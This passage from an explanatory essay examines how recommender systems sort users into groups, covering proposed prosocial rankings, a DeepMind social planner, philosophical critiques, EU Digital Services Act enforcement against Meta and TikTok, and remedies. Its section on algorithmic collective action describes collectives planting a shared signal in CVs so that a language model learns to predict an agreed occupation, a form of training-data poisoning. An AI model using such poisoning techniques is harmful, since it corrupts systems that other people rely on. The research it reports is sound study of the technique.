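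Suppose a woman is equally attached to her chess club and her town, and two posts compete for her attention. The chess post scores 0.6 in the club, the town post scores 0.5 in the town, and each scores zero elsewhere. If both communities have a weight of 1, the town post gets 0.5/(0.6 + 0.5), or 45 per cent, of her attention. If the town pays to double its weight, this rises to 1.0/(0.6 + 1.0), or 63 per cent, with no change in the post or her interests. A rich community could therefore become more prominent in its members' lives than a poor one. Weyl and colleagues propose supporting communities that can't yet pay, which would reduce this problem if the support were large enough.

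The proposal describes experiments that platforms could run but reports no trial of the full design. For example, Weyl and colleagues suggest that TikTok show users which communities it has placed them in and see whether they begin to manage their memberships. TIME reports that the Project Liberty Institute, where co-author Audrey Tang is a senior fellow, is investing in the network of services around Bluesky, where outsiders can test their own feeds.

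### Recommending towards the opinions of friends

A *socially aware recommender* uses the opinions of a user's friends to set how far its recommendations depart from her own opinions. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) proposes recommending content close to the average opinion of a user and everyone within a chosen number of network steps from her.

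Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1, with Dora at 0.8 and her friends Eli, Gus and Hana at 0.6, 0.4 and −0.6. An ordinary recommender would show Dora posts near 0.8. With one step, the new recommender would look for posts near 0.3, the average of all four. Without Hana, the average would be 0.6. The method therefore depends on friendships between people with opposing opinions, and does nothing for people whose friends all think as they do.

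Schüepp and colleagues tested the idea on 600 simulated users. Including people up to three steps away made the clusters of opinion much less distinct. Users stayed fairly satisfied, which here means that posts were close to their own opinions. Going to six steps reduced the clustering further but lowered satisfaction considerably. The researchers also used a real Facebook network of 4,039 people, but invented their opinions, giving similar ones to people in the same part of the network. No real users tried the recommender in these tests, so nobody knows whether they would accept its suggestions or find them dull.

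The proposals optimise different things and have reached different stages of testing:

| Method | What it tries to increase | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Social planner | Players' money and the quality of recommendations | Games with people |
| Bridging-based ranking | Approval from people who usually disagree | Facebook's test on comments; related rankings tested on three platforms |
| *Prosocial Media* | Attention to posts that unite a community or represent its debates | No trial reported |
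| Socially aware recommender | Closeness to the average opinion in a user's social circle | Simulations |

### The same method with a different reward

Reinforcement learning trains the planner to increase whatever reward its designers choose, which need not be cooperation. Whoever controls the reward therefore decides what kind of group the planner tries to build.

An employer who feared a strike could reward a planner for keeping night-shift workers from forming a close-knit group. A government could reward one for isolating the best-connected members of a protest movement. The training would work much as it did at DeepMind, with the planner learning from simulated people which suggestions produced the desired pattern of ties. Hostility could also result without anyone choosing it as a goal. If quarrels kept users on an app, a planner rewarded for time spent there could learn to bring together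 people who quarrel.

There is already evidence that such methods can do harm as well as good. McKee and colleagues tested a program that simply created as many links as possible, and cooperation among 208 people fell much faster than in networks that never changed. On X, Piccardi and colleagues made users' feelings towards the other party warmer by moving hostile posts down and colder by moving them up. Gomez-Zara and colleagues warn that a badly designed or harmful nudge could just as easily deepen segregation.

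However, a planner that is good at encouraging cooperation might not be as good at destroying it. Players in the DeepMind game could refuse the planner's recommendations, and they would probably be more willing to cut ties with a freeloader than with a generous neighbour. People have less protection against a ranked feed, because they can't object to it hiding a post they never knew about.

A planner that promotes cooperation can also do harm. Companies that fix prices cooperate very well, as do many extremist groups. In the game, a high cooperation rate is always good because there are no outsiders for the players to harm. On a real platform, a designer would also have to consider what the group was cooperating to do.

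### What the games leave out

The people in these games have no history with each other. Gomez-Zara and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory teams "do not have a past or a future". A player who drops a link loses a stranger known only from a few rounds, whereas someone who drops a friend of ten years may also lose the friend's family, a regular invitation to dinner and a lift to work. A planner trained on simulated strangers could not account for those losses.

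The games also leave out differences in status. No player can fire another, and everyone can see who cooperated. In a warehouse, the manager might see a worker who refuses overtime as a defector, while the night shift sees her as the most loyal person there. A platform would have to decide whose view to use before it could tell a planner whom to move to the edge of the network.

Leaving is also more limited in a game, because players can stop but can't take their money to a friendlier group. Outside the laboratory, people whom a planner has left with few connections might go elsewhere, perhaps to a group of others who have been pushed out. The planner's figures would then improve because the most difficult members had left. McKee and colleagues suggest that future research could let people opt out of dealing with the planner, and researchers would need to follow those who did.

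The DeepMind experiment measured cooperation and ties over about 27 minutes, so it can't show whether the players became a lasting group. To test this, the researchers could switch the planner off after round 15 and continue the game for another 15 rounds. If cooperation held up, the players would have maintained it themselves. The researchers could also ask each player to divide money between a group member and an equally generous stranger, as in Tajfel's experiments. Giving the group member more would be some evidence of attachment, though the player might also expect a favour in return.

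The players in the game agreed to take part and could reject each recommendation. Consent is harder to obtain on a platform, where one person's acceptance can change the network around people who were never asked. McKee and colleagues argue that the communities affected should be able to help steer such systems, or to resist and withdraw from them. That would require telling people what the system is doing. In Shirado and Christakis's experiment, the bots that let people drop defectors remained effective even when players knew which of their neighbours were bots and which offers came from them.

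## When is this a harm, and what can users and the law do about it?

A system that sorts people without asking them can help them. The 25-year-old from Newcastle who watched videos from a profile without her name worked out who she was partly with the help of strangers like her. The app could hardly have found those videos without comparing her with other users. Someone in a small town may have no neighbour with the same illness, faith or sexuality, and would have little chance of coming across such people online if the feed ignored what they watched.

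Critics of algorithmic sorting have to explain what is wrong with it. Some say it makes people less authentic, some that it treats them unfairly because of odd patterns in their data, and some that it secretly steers whom they associate with. A platform could do one of these without doing the others.

### Can a feed make someone less authentic?

Brown thinks recommenders can make people less authentic in one way and more authentic in another. He thinks being authentic partly means acting on desires one endorses on reflection, an idea he takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but would rather paint. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every morning, but she doesn't want to have that desire. Being authentic also takes self-understanding, because she can't act on her wish to paint until she has noticed it.

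Recommenders do badly on the first part because they learn mostly from what people do. If a man stops at a video for twelve seconds, he may have loved it, hated it, been distracted by someone talking to him, or watched it while wishing he were someone who wouldn't. The program records the same twelve seconds in each case and will probably show him more videos of that kind.

Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set hard-to-override limits on their own phone use. About 78 per cent set limits that actually constrained them, and the experiment cut average screen time by 22 minutes a day. Many people evidently use their phones more than they would like. But the experiment measured screen time, so it can't show that a feed had turned anyone into a person they didn't want to be.

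Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. Another philosopher, Casey Doyle, argues that people who rely on an algorithm to learn what they feel give up responsibility for making up their own minds. Brown replies that the suggestions prompted a question only House could answer, and that she didn't defer to the algorithm.

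A feed can also lead users to false conclusions about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman from a conservative family, whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must still behave like a conservative, so she sees less of her relatives. But the recommender may have chosen the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. In that case, she was wrong about how she behaves and distanced herself from her family because of that mistake.

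One reply is that other people constantly recommend who we should become. Parents push their children towards law, friends approve or disapprove of a new boyfriend, and university rankings influence where people study and whom they meet. If outside influence made a life inauthentic, nobody's life would be authentic. Brown agrees, and calls us all "recommended selves".

The complaint has to be about something that feeds do and good advisers don't. Brown answers that advisers can give reasons. If Farah's sister told her she was turning into their mother, Farah could ask what she meant and perhaps laugh it off. The feed gives no reasons she could question. A friend also usually wants her to be happy, while a platform benefits from keeping her on the app. But these are differences of degree. The lawyer's parents had their own motives for wanting a lawyer in the family, and a careers office that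 kept its reasons secret would be open to the same complaint as TikTok.

Lara and del Valle (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, they argue that recommenders cause "identity inertia", because a program that learns from a person's past keeps offering her more of it, even after she has decided to change. This is probably true of someone trying to give up gambling videos, but it isn't true of House, or of Ana on the small video site, where a recommendation made her history more like Cleo's. Their case is mainly philosophical, and experiments are needed to show whether inertia is common.

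They also doubt that asking users for ratings would help, since a rating records what someone liked, not what she wants to like. They propose a "Socratic" recommender, a chatbot that would ask users whether their wishes are consistent, fit the facts and take other views into account. Brown favours recommenders that explain their recommendations, for instance by telling Farah whether "users like you" means people who behave like her or people who live near her. He also sees a risk in giving people too much control. If Spotify had played House only what she asked for, she would probably never have seen the playlist.

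### Unfair treatment of groups without a name

Being miscategorized by a bank can cost a person money, which is a more serious harm than the annoyance of being miscategorized by a video app. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, gives examples of companies that sort people by traits with no obvious bearing on the decision. Dutch insurers have charged people more for living in a flat with a number such as 4A. Lenders have judged loan applicants by how fast they scroll and whether they use capital letters, and job applicants have done better if they applied through Chrome.

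Wachter calls the people whom such systems treat alike *algorithmic groups*. Some have a description that anyone can understand, such as dog owners or sad teenagers. Others share a pattern of mouse movements that no human could put into words. Her argument applies whether or not they are groups in the social sense, because a bank can refuse people a loan for the same reason even if they never meet.

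Discrimination law rarely helps groups that algorithms create, such as people who scroll slowly. It protects traits such as sex and ethnicity, and lawyers usually justify this on the grounds that people can't change these traits, that the traits seldom matter for the decision, and that the groups who share them have a history of oppression and are recognised by society as groups. Slow scrollers have no such history or recognition. They are protected only if a lawyer can show that they are mostly, say, older women. Wachter reports that the European Court of Justice has long opposed adding new traits to the list.

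She argues that they suffer the same harm anyway, because they lose access to loans, jobs or housing for reasons outside their control. A man can't change his age because of when he was born. He can't change his scrolling score either, but only because of how the lender built its system. Wachter calls this *artificial immutability* and traces it to five features of such systems:

- *Opacity*: he doesn't know that the lender has put him in a group, or which one.
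- *Vagueness*: the lender tells him that "online behaviour" counts, but not which behaviour or how much.
- *Instability*: the rule changes before he can adapt to it.
- *Involuntariness and invisibility*: the system records things he doesn't notice or can't help, such as his eye movements.
- *Lack of a social concept*: the pattern has no name, so he couldn't work on it even if he saw it.

Transparency solves only some of these problems. A candidate who learns that interview software tracks her eyes still can't do much about how they move. Wachter therefore wants decision rules to be stable and ethically acceptable as well as open, and to have a proven or at least intuitive link to what is being decided. School grades meet these conditions fairly well for university admission, because pupils know years ahead that grades will count and can work to improve them. She also supports a "right to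 reasonable inferences", which would require organisations to justify in advance the data they use, the conclusions they draw from it and the accuracy of their methods.

There are philosophical reasons to doubt that algorithmic groups need protection *as groups*. A group suffers discrimination if it is systematically disadvantaged, even if nobody has heard of it, but there is little information on whether this has happened to any algorithmic group. A lender that penalizes people who scroll slowly does them limited harm if every other lender ignores how they scroll. On this view, it would be better to protect individuals from being repeatedly disadvantaged, whatever groups they are in.

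Suppose five lenders each refuse a tenth of applicants because of some quirk in their data. If the quirks are unrelated, only one applicant in 100,000 will be refused by all five. If the lenders all buy the same score, they will all refuse the same tenth. That tenth is systematically disadvantaged, even if nobody can say what its members have in common. But the applicant refused by all five lenders in the first case belongs to five different groups, none of which has done badly overall, so a law that protected groups would not help her. Wachter's right to reasonable inferences could help in both cases, because each applicant could challenge the reasoning without first proving which group she was in, so the two sides disagree more about what the harm is than about how to remedy it.

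### A law about classes and a system about networks

Recommenders pose a further problem for discrimination law because they can disadvantage people through their position in a network. *The Structuring Work of Algorithms* (boyd, 2023) argues that anti-discrimination laws start from a "class" of people and "have no conception of networks". The American Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, names race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but a machine learning system can disadvantage people without using a list of such categories.

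In the earlier example of two rings of friends, suppose Ivo, who is in Hana's ring, wants to hire someone. A program that suggests friends of friends can suggest Ivo to Dora, because Dora knows Hana. It will never suggest him to Fay, whose friends know nobody outside their own ring. Fay misses a chance at a job, which is a realistic loss given LinkedIn's experiments, but people who don't know Hana are not a recognized class.

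If one ring were mostly Black and the other mostly white, a lawyer would have stronger grounds for a discrimination claim. Lawyers distinguish direct discrimination, such as refusing someone because of her race, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one race at a particular disadvantage. Friend suggestions based on mutual contacts could be indirect discrimination. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, argue that some algorithmic discrimination through *proxies*, meaning data that stand in for a trait such as race, fits neither type and is best understood as a third.

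Since people tend to befriend others like themselves, many disadvantages of this kind probably follow familiar social divisions such as race, but this is hard to prove. A claimant would have to compare outcomes for people of different races, and a platform that never asked for anyone's race may not have the data. boyd points out that the American state had to collect data about its official categories so that people could bring discrimination claims. Nobody collects comparable data on who is two steps away from an employer in a social network.

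### Steering people apart

People have always steered whom others meet. Teachers decide who sits together, and hosts invite two single friends to the same dinner. Most guests would forgive the host if they found out it was deliberate. People have a serious complaint about covert steering when they would object if they knew about it, particularly if it serves someone else at their expense.

boyd describes a case that seems to qualify. Employers use scheduling software to allocate shifts, and she writes that the software commonly does so in a way that gives workers few opportunities to form relationships, which makes it harder for them to start a union. Suppose that 20 people work in shifts of five. In fixed teams, each would spend 20 shifts with the same four colleagues. If the software mixed them as evenly as possible, each would work with all 19 others, but only about four times each. The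 night-shift workers who cover for each other every week might never have become a group under the second schedule.

Discrimination law does not cover schedules that keep workers apart, because the software treats all the workers alike. Laws that protect union activity might apply, but workers would have to prove what the schedule was for. boyd's essay gives no figures for how common such schedules are or how well they work. The schedules might even backfire, since a worker who has met all 19 colleagues can spread news of a meeting more widely than one who knows four.

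The woman who watched "no sabo" videos had less to complain about. TikTok didn't tell her why it chose them, but she liked them and probably wouldn't have minded knowing. The same program can be much worse for someone else. In November 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* described a "rabbit hole effect", in which people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. A lonely teenager might find comfort in others who feel the same, or might sink further. The program selects videos the same way in both cases, so researchers would have to follow how such users fare to learn which is more common.

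### Telling the app what you want

The simplest remedy is to let users correct the system. *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a tool that shows users a list of topics Instagram has drawn up from their activity. When they change the list, the system revises their recommendations. Instagram began testing "Your Algorithm" on its short videos in October 2025, added it to the Explore page in April 2026 and extended it to the main feed in June.

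This answers part of Brown's complaint, because users can state wishes that don't show in their behaviour. The man who keeps stopping at videos he despises can remove the topic. How much this helps depends on what the program does when he removes "celebrity gossip" and then watches a clip about an actor's divorce. If the program gives more weight to the clip than to his list, the topic will be back in his feed within a week. Instagram could measure the tool's effect by giving it to a random half of its users and comparing the two groups' feeds three months later.

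Topic lists also show people labels they may never have seen. A woman who had watched a few running videos might find "marathon training" on the list and start to think of herself as a runner, much as people who believed an advert had been targeted at them came to see themselves as more sophisticated. The list would then encourage an identity while giving her control over the videos, but it wouldn't introduce her to other runners.

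Many people may never open the list. Brown cites work by Stray and others, who found that many users don't see the value of the controls platforms offer. He adds that this finding covers existing controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts of one kind, and may not apply to more ambitious ones, such as feeds from outside companies or a recommender that users can talk to.

A deeper objection is that controls assume people already know what they want. Mbioh argues in *Beyond Possessive Agency* that European and British law treats a person's will as something she owns and brings to the platform, and so overlooks systems that help to form it. He bases this partly on how accurately recommenders now predict what people will do, but accuracy alone can't show that a program has changed anyone. His point is stronger for someone like House, who couldn't have put "sapphic music" on a list before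 she knew she would like it.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, some control over feeds is a legal right. The Digital Services Act contains five rules that bear directly on sorting:

| Article | What it requires | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | No designs that manipulate users or undermine their choices | Online platforms |
| 26 | Information on why a user sees an advert, and no adverts based on profiling with sensitive data | Online platforms |
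| 27 | An explanation of the main factors behind recommendations, and easy access to any choice of feed | Online platforms |
| 28(2) | No adverts based on profiling for minors | Online platforms |
| 38 | At least one feed option without profiling | The largest platforms and search engines |

In the best-known test of these rules, the Dutch organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025 because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October that this breached Articles 27 and 38. Having to choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue", and the court ordered Meta to remember each Dutch user's choice and make the option easy to find.

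Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4 per cent of users couldn't see them until at least mid-March. On 10 March an appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to 10 million euros. By then, according to Bits of Freedom (2026), Meta had stopped disputing that it had broken the law and was contesting only procedural points, such as whether the case was urgent. The order applies only in the Netherlands. In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which can check how the lower courts applied the law but won't re-examine the facts.

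The case also casts doubt on the audits the Act requires. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which reviews several of them, quotes EY, Meta's auditor, as finding that users could choose their feed through a "directly and easily accessible" function. The Amsterdam court found that the function was not easily accessible. The apps may have changed between the audit and the lawsuit, but the auditors may also have found the function easily because they knew where to look. *Beyond the Checkbox* criticises the audits for overlooking how users experience the controls.

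Other complaints are still open, including one against YouTube from EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations. EDRi argues that people who switch off profiling there don't get a real alternative. Fabbri notes that by late July 2026 the European Commission, the main enforcer for the largest platforms, had not explained exactly what an easily accessible choice should look like. The Commission has concentrated on risks to health and safety. Besides its finding on TikTok's rabbit holes, it preliminarily found in July that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations.

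The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a December press release about scam adverts, explains that the company can inspect the file and reply to the preliminary finding before any penalty. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. None of these findings is about how recommenders form or strengthen groups.

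### What a feed without profiling would change

Even where opting out is easy, most people may not want to. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* reports a survey of 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States, in which about 20 per cent said they would opt out of personalised recommendations. The number who actually do so could be much lower. Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram now have an opt-out that lasts, so Meta's records could show how many use it and how many later change their minds.

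Switching is likely to have modest effects on groups at first, because users who switch keep the accounts they already follow, as in the X experiment. It would matter more for a new user who follows nobody. She would be less likely to end up in a group of angry strangers, but if she had a rare illness, she would also be less likely to find others who have it.

The platform may also go on sorting people who have switched to the non-profiled feed. Article 38 is about the feed that users see, and a company could stop using a profile without deleting it. The EDPB (2025), the board of European data protection authorities, says in its guidelines that platforms should not continue to collect and process data to profile a user while she has the non-profiled feed on. If a platform did so anyway, it would have an up-to-date profile of her even if she switched back after a year. The EDPB also says that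 platforms should not nudge people towards the profiled feed.

### Limits on sensitive traits

Tech Policy Press' *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* explains that Article 26 bans adverts targeted through profiling that uses the special categories of data in European privacy law. These include ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and political opinions. A Facebook category such as "African American affinity" would be very hard to defend under this rule.

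The ban has gaps. It covers only adverts, so a recommender could still use a guess about someone's sexuality to choose ordinary videos for her. It also doesn't cover groups such as dog owners or slow scrollers. And an advertiser who can't select an ethnic group may be able to select an interest that most of its members share. American advertisers, for example, could select readers of a Spanish-language news source. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that Article 38 fills part of the gap, because adverts are recommendations too, so users of the largest platforms should be able to turn off personalised adverts altogether.

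The ban on profiling minors has a similar weakness. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) used six automated TikTok accounts that posed as users of different ages and interests, and classified the 7,095 videos they received over ten days. TikTok's formal adverts to the supposed minors showed little sign of personalisation, as the law requires. But many people who promote products on TikTok are ordinary creators, and their videos fall outside the rule even when openly labelled as advertising. TikTok can therefore still show a teenager a video in which her favourite athlete recommends a protein powder, even though it may not target her with a formal advert for one.

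### Users who change the data together

One person who misleads a recommender changes little except her own feed, but thousands who do it in the same way can change what the system learns about everyone. Computer scientists call this *algorithmic collective action*. The women on Xiaohongshu who tagged their posts "Baby Supplemental Food" to avoid male viewers practised a version of it.

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when two groups try to influence the same algorithm at once. In one set of experiments, a language model learned to predict people's occupations from their CVs. The members of a collective all added the same signal to their CVs and changed their recorded occupation to one they had agreed on. The model then learned to connect the signal with that occupation, so that it would predict the occupation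 for any later CV containing the signal. A single collective could succeed almost every time. When a second collective added its own signal, the success rate could drop to nearly 25 per cent, although neither had set out to harm the other. Both were training the same model, and what it learned from one collective could interfere with what it learned from the other.

In a second set of experiments, collectives changed film ratings to push particular films up or down. Some collectives had members with similar tastes, and others were mixed. Size mattered more than similarity, and neither the most uniform nor the most mixed collectives did best. The researchers simulated the collectives by altering existing datasets and didn't have to persuade anyone to take part, so these results are no evidence against Bourdieu's idea that similar people are easier to organise.

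On a live platform, most of the effort would go into persuading people to take part. Participants would have to find each other, agree on a signal, trust strangers to use it, and keep going without seeing whether it worked. Users who do all this to escape a platform's category will have exchanged messages and may well have begun to think of themselves as a group, one that the platform's operators never intended.

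### Which steps a remedy can interrupt

The remedies act at different points in the sequence from category (1) to similar treatment (2), ties (3), identification (4) and survival without the system (5):

| Remedy | Steps it can interrupt | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Topic controls | 2 | Existing ties; may encourage 4 by showing people a label |
| Feed without profiling | 2 and some of 3; also 1 if the platform stops building the profile | Accounts people already follow |
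| Ban on sensitive data in adverts | 1 and 2, for adverts | Ordinary posts and closely related interests |
| Right to reasonable inferences (proposed) | 1 and 2, for important decisions | Most of what a feed shows |
| No suggestions for certain groups, as Facebook promised for political ones | 3 | People who join through friends or a search |
| Collective action | 1 and 2 | May create 3 and 4 |

No remedy in the table directly interrupts the last two steps, and it is hard to see how a law could do so without restricting people's freedom to choose whom they associate with. If thirty people who reply to the same activist every evening all switched to a chronological feed, they would still follow each other and could still meet in the replies. The switch would mainly affect someone outside the group who might have joined if the algorithm had shown her the conversation.
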